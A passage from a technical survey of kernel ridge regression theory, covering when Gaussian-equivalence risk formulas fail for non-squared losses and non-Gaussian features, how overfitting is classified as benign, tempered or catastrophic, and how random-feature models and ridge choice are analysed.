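1 + 2h_2(t) + h_3(t),

where h_2 and h_3 are the normalized Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 and 3. The other replaces h_2(t) and h_3(t) with random combinations of all the Hermite polynomials of the same degree in the 50 coordinates, scaled to the same variance. The Gaussian surrogate gives identical predictions for both targets, since they have the same weight at each degree. Wen and colleagues trained with squared or hinge loss and measured the test error as squared error or as the fraction of misclassified inputs.

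| Training loss | Test loss | Random polynomial | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Gaussian prediction correct | Correct |
| Squared | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |

For the one-direction target, changing either loss alone makes the prediction fail. This does not require unusual data, since the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances.

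### The quadratic example worked out

Wen and colleagues explain the result with a simpler model, in which the features are all the degree-2 Hermite polynomials. These are the products x_i x_j with i < j and the functions (x_i² − 1)/√2, and for d = 50 there are 1,275 of them. Any linear combination of these features can be written as

f(x) = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

for a symmetric matrix B. If B has eigenvalues b_k, then f is the sum of the terms b_k(z_k² − 1)/√2, where the z_k are independent standard Gaussians. Let Σ b_k² = 1, so that f has variance 1. The fourth moment of f is then

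3 + 12 Σ b_k⁴,

while a standard Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3. For a random polynomial with d = 50, the largest eigenvalue of B is about 0.28 in absolute value and the fourth moment is about 3.5. As d grows, f becomes Gaussian. For the one-direction target h_2(t), the matrix B has a single eigenvalue equal to 1, and the fourth moment is 15 in every dimension.

Now fit the target by ridge regression without label noise. The fitted weights are approximately L times the true weights plus a remainder, where L is the learnability. The matrix of the remainder has only small eigenvalues, so its contribution to the prediction is Gaussian. If T is the value of the target at a new input, the prediction is

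f̂ ≈ L·T + c·G,

where G is a standard Gaussian independent of T, and c is a constant. This holds for both targets with the same L and c. But T is Gaussian for the random polynomial, whereas it equals (t² − 1)/√2 for the one-direction target.

Suppose the ridge is tiny and n is half the number of features. Then L = 1/2, as in the earlier example with 200 equal eigenvalues, and c = 1/2. The squared test error is (1 − L)² + c² = 0.5 for both targets, as the spectral risk formula predicts. But the error rates differ if we use the sign of f̂ to predict the sign of T. For the random polynomial, the sign is wrong 25% of the time, which matches the Gaussian prediction. For the one-direction target, it is wrong about 29% of the time, barely better than the 32% error rate from always guessing that T is negative.

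So the spectral risk formula can predict a KRR classifier's squared error exactly while a Gaussian approximation gives the wrong error rate. If the training loss is not squared error, the distribution of T affects training too, because it changes how much each sample contributes to the objective. L and c then differ from their Gaussian values, and even the squared test error changes.

### Keeping one non-Gaussian feature

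Wen and colleagues propose to repair the surrogate by leaving one feature unchanged. In the quadratic example, they keep the true value (t² − 1)/√2 along the target's direction in feature space and replace everything orthogonal to it with independent Gaussians. They call the result the conditional Gaussian equivalent model. It is nearly as easy to analyse as the full surrogate, since one can condition on t and apply the usual Gaussian tools to the rest.

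The same idea works for random features. If the label depends on s directions, where s stays fixed as d grows, the model keeps the s projections and the s(s + 1)/2 quadratic functions of them. Products of a kept projection with the other coordinates behave like independent Gaussian features at this scale, so Gaussian features can replace them. When the label depends only on polynomials of degree 2 or more that are themselves nearly Gaussian, the model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one, which is why the random polynomial caused no trouble. For sample sizes of order d³ and above, Wen and colleagues expect that higher-degree terms must also be kept.

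For losses other than squared error, the Gaussian surrogate is incomplete until we say how it generates labels, because the same labels can be described in several ways. Suppose a label depends on t², where t is Gaussian. We can treat t as the hidden signal and make the square part of the labelling rule. Or we can treat t² as the signal and replace it with a Gaussian variable, which is wrong because t² is never negative. When n and d are proportional, the Gaussian model is correct under the first description and fails under the second. For squared loss, this choice does not arise if the surrogate matches the second moments of the features and labels.

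Wen and colleagues proved that the conditional model gives the right training and test errors under several conditions. The loss must be convex with three bounded derivatives, which excludes the hinge loss. They say that the proof needs only minor adjustments for squared loss. The activation must be a polynomial whose linear part shrinks slowly as d grows, which excludes ReLU. The ridge may shrink as d grows but cannot be zero, and the test-error theorem also needs some curvature in the loss. In their simulations, the conditional model remained accurate when some of these conditions failed.

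The two models also make different predictions about when a classifier can fit its training data perfectly. With d = 50 and 1,125 samples, Wen and colleagues varied the number of random features and measured how often the features could separate the two classes. The transition to separability was sharp. The conditional model predicted its location closely, but the Gaussian model's prediction was wrong.

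### Two-peaked features and mixed losses

The failure does not require curved features. The 2026 paper on universality breakdown also varies the loss in the experiment with two-peaked features described earlier. A linear model generates the labels, and the loss is

(1 − η)(f − y)² + η|f − y|.

When η = 0, the Gaussian surrogate gives the correct risk, even though the predictions are visibly non-Gaussian. When η > 0, the loss includes some absolute error, and the surrogate gives the wrong risk. The features are the same in both cases, so the change of loss alone causes the failure.

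To predict the risk in such cases, the paper derives a system of equations that uses the actual distribution of ⟨μ, ψ(x)⟩ instead of a Gaussian one. For squared loss with linear labels, this distribution enters only through its second moments, and the equations reduce to the familiar ones for ridge regression, but they generally do not for other losses.

This general theory depends on a conjecture and on an assumption about the fitted weights. For Gaussian features, a known theorem replaces an optimization over a large random matrix with one that involves only two random vectors. The paper conjectures that a similar comparison holds for features that satisfy its concentration assumption, and derives its equations from this conjecture. It also assumes that the fitted weights are Gaussian, and reports no known empirical counterexample when n and p are proportional. The experiments comparing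 real features with their surrogates do not depend on the conjecture or on the assumption of Gaussian weights.

### Clusters and digits

Real data often form clusters, which makes them non-Gaussian in some directions. According to Wen and colleagues, Pesce and co-authors showed in 2023 that replacing a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a single Gaussian of the same covariance can give the wrong risk. This happens if the direction that generates the labels is correlated with the data's structure, or if the clusters have different covariances.

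The ansatz fails in these two cases for different reasons. Suppose there are two clusters with equal covariance, centred at m and −m, and the labels depend on the projection on m. The distribution of that projection can have two peaks, and a good fit has to use the projection, so the distribution of its predictions can have two peaks too. Quadratic forms can still concentrate, and the difficulty is the one described above for other losses and for nonlinear labels. If one cluster is much more spread out than the other, all the features share a random scale, as in the coin-toss example, and the ansatz can predict the wrong risk even for ridge regression with linear labels.

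Pesce and co-authors found that the training error stays universal for squared loss with a vanishing ridge and more samples than parameters. When the labels are linear in the features with noise variance σ², least squares with p features removes the noise along p of the n directions, so the average training error is σ²(1 − p/n) whatever the distribution of the features.

The 2026 paper merges the MNIST digits 3 and 6 into one class and 4 and 7 into the other, and fits a linear classifier to the raw pixels. The classifier's scores are clearly non-Gaussian. A performance estimate that treats them as Gaussian is well off the measured value, and so is the performance on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images. The paper's equations, which keep the non-Gaussian part of the score, predict the measured performance accurately.

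This is consistent with the results of Canatar et al. and Simon et al., who accurately predicted KRR's risk on MNIST. They trained with squared loss and measured squared error, the only combination of training loss and error measure in Wen et al.'s experiment for which the Gaussian prediction held for both targets.

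## Overfitting and model size: conclusions drawn from the assumption and what has been proved

Theorists use the spectral risk formula to predict learning curves and to answer general questions, such as how harmful it is to fit noisy labels exactly and whether a larger model is better. The answers are usually theorems about the formula, so they hold for KRR itself only where the formula is accurate. Some have also been proved without assuming Gaussian features.

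### Three kinds of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* sorts kernels by what happens to the test risk of ridgeless regression on noisy labels as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the risk approaches a larger finite value, and catastrophic if the risk goes to infinity.

This classification mixes the harm from overfitting with the difficulty of the target. Zhou and colleagues separate the two by defining the cost of overfitting as the ratio of the risk of ridgeless regression to the risk of KRR with the best ridge, at the same n. They classify kernels by the limit of E_0, the overfitting coefficient at zero ridge. If E_0 tends to 1, overfitting is benign for every target. If E_0 tends to infinity and the labels are noisy, overfitting is catastrophic for every target. If the limit is in between,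 overfitting is tempered, although the cost may still tend to 1 for particular targets.

### Why the cost is at most E_0

Zhou and colleagues proved that the predicted cost of overfitting never exceeds E_0, whatever the target. Write R(δ) for the predicted risk at ridge δ. The overfitting coefficient is at least 1 at every ridge, so

R(δ) ≥ Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ².

Raising the ridge raises κ and lowers every learnability, so the right-hand side is smallest at zero ridge, where it equals R(0)/E_0. Therefore R(0) ≤ E_0 · R(δ) for every δ.

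No smaller bound works for all targets. If the labels are pure noise, the best predictor is zero, with risk σ², and ridgeless regression has a predicted risk of E_0σ². The cost of overfitting also approaches E_0 for any target that KRR with the best ridge eventually learns completely, since only noise is left. For other targets it can be much lower. In the earlier example with 200 equal eigenvalues and 100 samples, E_0 is 2, but the risk is 0.70 at zero ridge and 0.674 at the best ridge, so overfitting raises the risk by only 4%.

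To find out when E_0 is close to 1, Zhou and colleagues use two measures of how evenly the eigenvalues beyond the k-th are spread:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1} and M_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both equal the number of remaining eigenvalues if these are all the same. For every k below n,

E_0 ≤ 1 / ((1 − k/n)² (1 − n/M_k)).

So overfitting raises test risk only slightly if a few leading eigenfunctions can represent the signal and the tail contains many more than n eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues, over which ridgeless regression can spread the noise. For example, with 10 eigenvalues equal to 1, another 100,000 equal to 0.00001, and n = 1,000, the bound at k = 10 is 1.031 and the exact value of E_0 is 1.020.

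The condition is also necessary. Let k_n be the smallest k < n such that k + r_k ≥ n. Then E_0 tends to 1 if and only if k_n/n and n/M_{k_n} both tend to zero. Bartlett and co-authors had already identified the same two requirements for benign overfitting in linear regression in 2020.

When the eigenvalues stay fixed as n grows, overfitting is benign if the limit of k/r_k is 0, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. Eigenvalues proportional to 1/(i log² i) give benign overfitting, but no common kernel is known to have them. For i^(−α) the limit is α − 1, so overfitting is tempered, which fits the earlier result that E_0 tends to α. For e^(−i), Σ L_i(1 − L_i) is very close to 1, so E_0 is almost exactly n and overfitting is catastrophic.

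If the formula's relative error for actual KRR is at most ε at zero ridge and at the best ridge, the true cost of overfitting is at most E_0(1 + ε)/(1 − ε). A version of the theorem therefore holds without Gaussian features under the conditions of Misiakiewicz and Saeed, for kernels whose tail is heavy enough that those conditions cover zero ridge.

Elsewhere the inequality can fail completely. In the coin-toss example, where 200 features all vanish for half of the inputs, E_0 is 2 at n = 400, but ridgeless regression has infinite risk. Adding a ridge keeps the risk finite.

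### What a proof about rates can settle

Overfitting is benign if the excess risk, which is the test risk minus σ², tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive finite limit, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. An upper bound with an unspecified constant is enough to show that overfitting is benign, or at least not catastrophic. Bartlett and co-authors proved benign overfitting in linear regression with bounds of this kind. Showing that overfitting is harmful requires a lower bound, and calculating the excess risk in the tempered case requires exact constants. For dependent features, the theorem of Gavrilopoulos and colleagues and the variance bounds in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* are only upper bounds, so they cannot show that overfitting is harmful.

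Proofs of benign overfitting without the ansatz exist mainly in high dimension. The theorem of Mei and colleagues for the sphere and hypercube gives the exact limit of the risk, even at zero ridge, when n lies well between two powers of the dimension d. When n is proportional to a power of d, the later theorems give a limiting risk with E_0 above 1, so overfitting is tempered. These results also show that *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* goes too far in concluding that work based on Gaussian features applies only with a strong ridge, though that conclusion is reasonable in the paper's fixed-dimensional setting.

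*Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) proves part of the classification in fixed dimension for features that need not be Gaussian. It assumes finitely many independent features, at least some constant multiple of n, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With power-law eigenvalues, the excess risk of ridgeless regression stays between two positive constants with high probability. With exponentially decaying eigenvalues, it is at least proportional to n, which is also how the formula's E_0 grows.

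The proof for power-law eigenvalues needs the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to be at least a constant times nλ_n. Independent features guarantee this bound, but real eigenfunctions often violate it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue became far too small when the features were sines or cosines of one variable.

Nearby inputs can cause this. For the Laplace kernel of width s, if two training points are a distance a apart, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at most 1 − exp(−a/s), which is about a/s when a is small compared with s. The closest pair among n random points on an interval is about 1/n² apart, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order 1/n², whereas nλ_n is of order 1/n.

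The Laplace kernel still overfits in a tempered way. Cheng and colleagues found that its test error stayed bounded for Gaussian inputs on a line even though the smallest eigenvalue vanished, and concluded that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The neural tangent kernel also has power-law eigenvalues, but its error kept growing in the earlier disk experiment. So power-law eigenvalues provably imply tempered overfitting for independent features, but this appears to be false for some kernels.

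Cheng and colleagues left open why the two kernels differ. The overshoot between nearby points, described earlier for smooth kernels, is a plausible explanation. On an interval the overshoot is tall but narrow, so it adds about nσ² to the mean squared error but only about σ to the mean absolute error. The kind of overfitting can therefore depend on the error measure. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that minimum-norm two-layer networks that interpolate noisy one-dimensional data overfit in a tempered way under absolute error and catastrophically under squared error.

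### Interpolation with common kernels in fixed dimension

Several proofs that do not assume Gaussian features show that, for common kernels in fixed dimension, ridgeless regression on noisy labels does not approach the best possible risk. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved this for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, even if the user picks the kernel width after seeing the data. *Learning Analysis of Kernel Ridgeless Regression with Asymmetric Kernel Learning* (2024) credits Buchholz (2022) with another such result in low dimension. *Mind the spikes* (Haas et al., 2023) extends the conclusion to functions that only partly fit the noise. The result is for random inputs, and the lower bound on the excess risk is the same for all widths between a multiple of n^(−1/d) and 1.

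Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, studied kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. Their inputs form an evenly spaced grid on a circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions. For every nonzero target with a square-integrable derivative, the excess risk stays above a positive constant at every kernel width, even if the width is chosen from the data.

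The reason is the aliasing described earlier. Ridgeless regression cannot tell apart waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n, so it divides what it sees among them in proportion to their eigenvalues. Suppose, as a simplification, that each such group contains m waves with equal eigenvalues and that the target is one wave. Dividing the noise among m waves reduces its contribution to the risk to σ²/m. But ridgeless regression also gives the target's own wave only a fraction 1/m of its weight, and the part of the target it misses is at least 1 − 1/m of the total. With ‖f*‖² for the average squared value of the target, the excess risk works out to

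(1 − 1/m)‖f*‖² + σ²/m.

This is a weighted average of the signal and the noise, so no choice of m makes it zero. A wide kernel (m near 1) fits almost all of the noise, while a narrow kernel (large m) loses the signal.

For the same eigenvalues, the spectral risk formula gives (1 − 1/m)‖f*‖² + σ²/(m − 1). This is close to the risk on the grid when the kernel is narrow, but at m = 1 it is infinite, whereas the risk on the grid is σ². The formula also predicts catastrophic overfitting for a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, but the general expression derived by Beaglehole and colleagues shows that fitting noise on the grid never adds more than σ² to the risk, for any kernel they consider.

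This means that the grid theorem establishes inconsistency but cannot distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. It does not refute the prediction for random inputs, because a grid is not a random sample. With random inputs, the overshoot between nearby points suggests that the Gaussian kernel's risk does grow without bound.

These results do not rule out benign overfitting with less common kernels. Beaglehole and colleagues added a narrow spike at zero distance to the Laplace kernel. The fitted function still passed through every noisy label but otherwise resembled KRR with a ridge. Haas and co-authors show in *Mind the spikes* that kernels with such spikes can overfit benignly in fixed dimension.

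### The Gaussian kernel with a changing width or dimension

Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, went beyond inconsistency and used the formula to compare ridgeless regression with the trivial predictor that always outputs zero. For inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, the outcome depends on the kernel width relative to the typical distance between neighbouring training points, which is of order n^(−1/(d−1)).

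- If the width is much smaller than the spacing, the predicted risk stays finite, but in the limit it is no better than that of the zero predictor.
- If the width is much larger, the predicted risk goes to infinity.
- If the two are comparable, the risk stays finite, but it is worse than that of the zero predictor once the noise is large enough compared with the target.

Medvedev and colleagues left open whether interpolation can beat the zero predictor in the third case when the noise is low. The simplified grid suggests that it can, since the interpolator's excess risk there is below ‖f*‖² whenever σ² < ‖f*‖².

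The proofs without Gaussian features confirm only part of this picture, namely that no width makes interpolation consistent, at least on the grid. The comparison with the zero predictor depends on constants, and the formula's constants are unreliable at zero ridge in low dimension. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may fail for the neural tangent kernel in fixed dimension, and for the Gaussian kernel they rely on experiments with MNIST and inputs on a sphere. Agreement in those experiments does not show that the formula is accurate in one or two dimensions as n goes to infinity.

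They also let the dimension grow much more slowly than any power of n. If d = log₂ n, the formula rules out benign overfitting for a broad class of inner-product kernels. If d grows like exp(√(log n)), the Gaussian kernel with a fixed width overfits benignly. But the sample sizes in the theorem grow very fast, from 65,536 in 16 dimensions to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in 256 dimensions, and the bound on the excess risk shrinks only at the rate 1/log n. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting for these kernels cover only dimensions that grow as a power of n.

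### Random features: Gaussian weights as well as Gaussian inputs

The ansatz also has a version for the random feature models introduced earlier. Such a model runs ridge regression on p features g(w_j, x), where g is a fixed function and w_1, …, w_p are random weight vectors. As p grows, it becomes KRR with the kernel

K(x,x') = average over w of g(w,x) g(w,x').

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the decomposition

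g(w,x) = Σ √λ_i ζ_i(w) φ_i(x).

The φ_i are the usual eigenfunctions, and the ζ_i are a matching set of functions that are orthonormal over the random weights. The extended ansatz replaces both sets with independent standard Gaussians. There are now two unknown constants, κ and γ, which solve

n = Σ L_i + δ/κ and p = Σ L_i + pκ/γ, with L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + γ).

With z = Σ L_i and q = Σ L_i², the predicted test risk is the quotient of

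Σ (1 − L_i − (κ/λ_i) L_i² · p/(p − q)) v_i² + σ²

and

1 − (q(p − 2z) + z²)/(n(p − q)).

When p is infinite, γ equals κ and this becomes the spectral risk formula. When p is finite, the learnabilities add up to at most the smaller of n and p, so the number of features limits learning in the same way as the number of samples.

The main theorem is that the predicted risk at the best ridge falls whenever the number of samples n or random features p increases, as long as KRR can learn some part of the target. With the best ridge, an infinitely wide model therefore has the lowest predicted risk for a given n. In the example with 200 equal eigenvalues, 100 samples and noise variance 0.1, the best achievable risk is about 0.875 with 200 random features, 0.719 with 1,000 and 0.674 with infinitely many.

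In the 2023 experiments, the predictions for models with 256 samples and a varying number of random ReLU features closely matched the measured training and test errors on CIFAR-10. A second test used Gaussian inputs and linear features with Gaussian weights. Both halves of the extended ansatz hold exactly in that case, so the test checks the derivation but not universality.

If g depends only on ⟨w, x⟩ and both vectors are uniform on the same sphere, the ζ_i are the same spherical harmonics as the φ_i. Everything said about the Gaussian replacement for inputs then applies to weights, with p in place of n. The replacement should be accurate in high dimension and can fail in low dimension when the ridge is small.

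The claim that infinitely many features are best probably needs much less than the full ansatz. For a fixed training set, the average of the predictors produced by different random weights has a squared error no higher than the average error of those predictors. Simon, Karkada and colleagues cite a result by Jacot and co-authors that this average predictor resembles KRR with a larger ridge. If so, KRR at its best ridge does at least as well as random features on average, whatever the distribution of the φ_i.

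The same reasoning does not settle how to divide a fixed number of features. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024), Ruben, Tong, Chaudhry and Pehlevan proved that, when the ridge is optimal, one large model beats an ensemble of smaller ones with the same total number of features. Their result is again about a closed-form risk estimate.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz proved such an estimate in 2024 without assuming Gaussian features. They showed that a deterministic formula approximates the test error of random feature ridge regression with a small relative error at finite sizes. The proof requires a concentration condition on the features, much like Misiakiewicz and Saeed's theory of KRR. They also used the formula to find how many features are enough to reach the best possible learning rate. This result needs only the rate to be right, whereas comparing two models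 of similar size requires accurate constants.

### When the best ridge is zero

Simon, Karkada and colleagues also used the formula to explain why KRR on images often does best with almost no ridge. Let the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) and the squared target coefficients as i^(−b), and write u = δ/(nκ), whose square is the predicted ratio of training risk to test risk. Since Σ L_i = (1 − u)n, the earlier integrals give E = α/(1 + (α − 1)u). Without noise, the remaining sum is proportional to ((1 − u)n)^(−(b−1)). The predicted risk is then proportional to

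1 / ((1 − u)^(b−1) (1 + (α − 1)u)).

A small ridge reduces the overfitting coefficient but also the amount of signal KRR learns. Without noise, the loss of signal outweighs the reduction in overfitting if b ≥ α, so zero ridge is best. If b < α, the best value is u = (α − b)/((α − 1)b). With noise, zero ridge remains best only if the noise variance, relative to the risk of noiseless ridgeless regression, is at most (b − α)/(α(α − 1)).

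The predictions below use the exponents that Wei and colleagues measured for kernels from image classifiers, and assume no label noise and exact power laws.

| Kernel | α, the limit of E_0 | b | Training risk / test risk at best ridge | Cost of interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random ResNet-18 | 1.54 | 1.066 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 1.27 | 1.181 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
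| CIFAR-100, random ResNet-34 | 1.48 | 1.016 | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 1.26 | 1.128 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

Every cost of overfitting is below E_0, as the theorem of Zhou and colleagues implies. Pretraining nearly eliminates the increase in test risk from interpolation, mainly because it brings b close to α.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction with convolutional neural tangent kernels on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The best ridge was close to zero on all three datasets and became clearly positive when they added label noise. The measured risk followed the predicted curve as the ridge varied, up to an overall factor.

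The condition b ≥ α comes from comparing two constant-factor effects near zero ridge, where the formula is least reliable in low dimension.

The ansatz is unnecessary when the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel. The squared coefficients then average λ_i, so b = α, and Bayes' rule shows that the best ridge is exactly σ² for any input distribution and any n. This ridge is zero without noise and positive with noise, which agrees with the formula. For other values of b, the exact threshold is a prediction that depends on the formula's constants, and it is best supported for high-dimensional data such as images.
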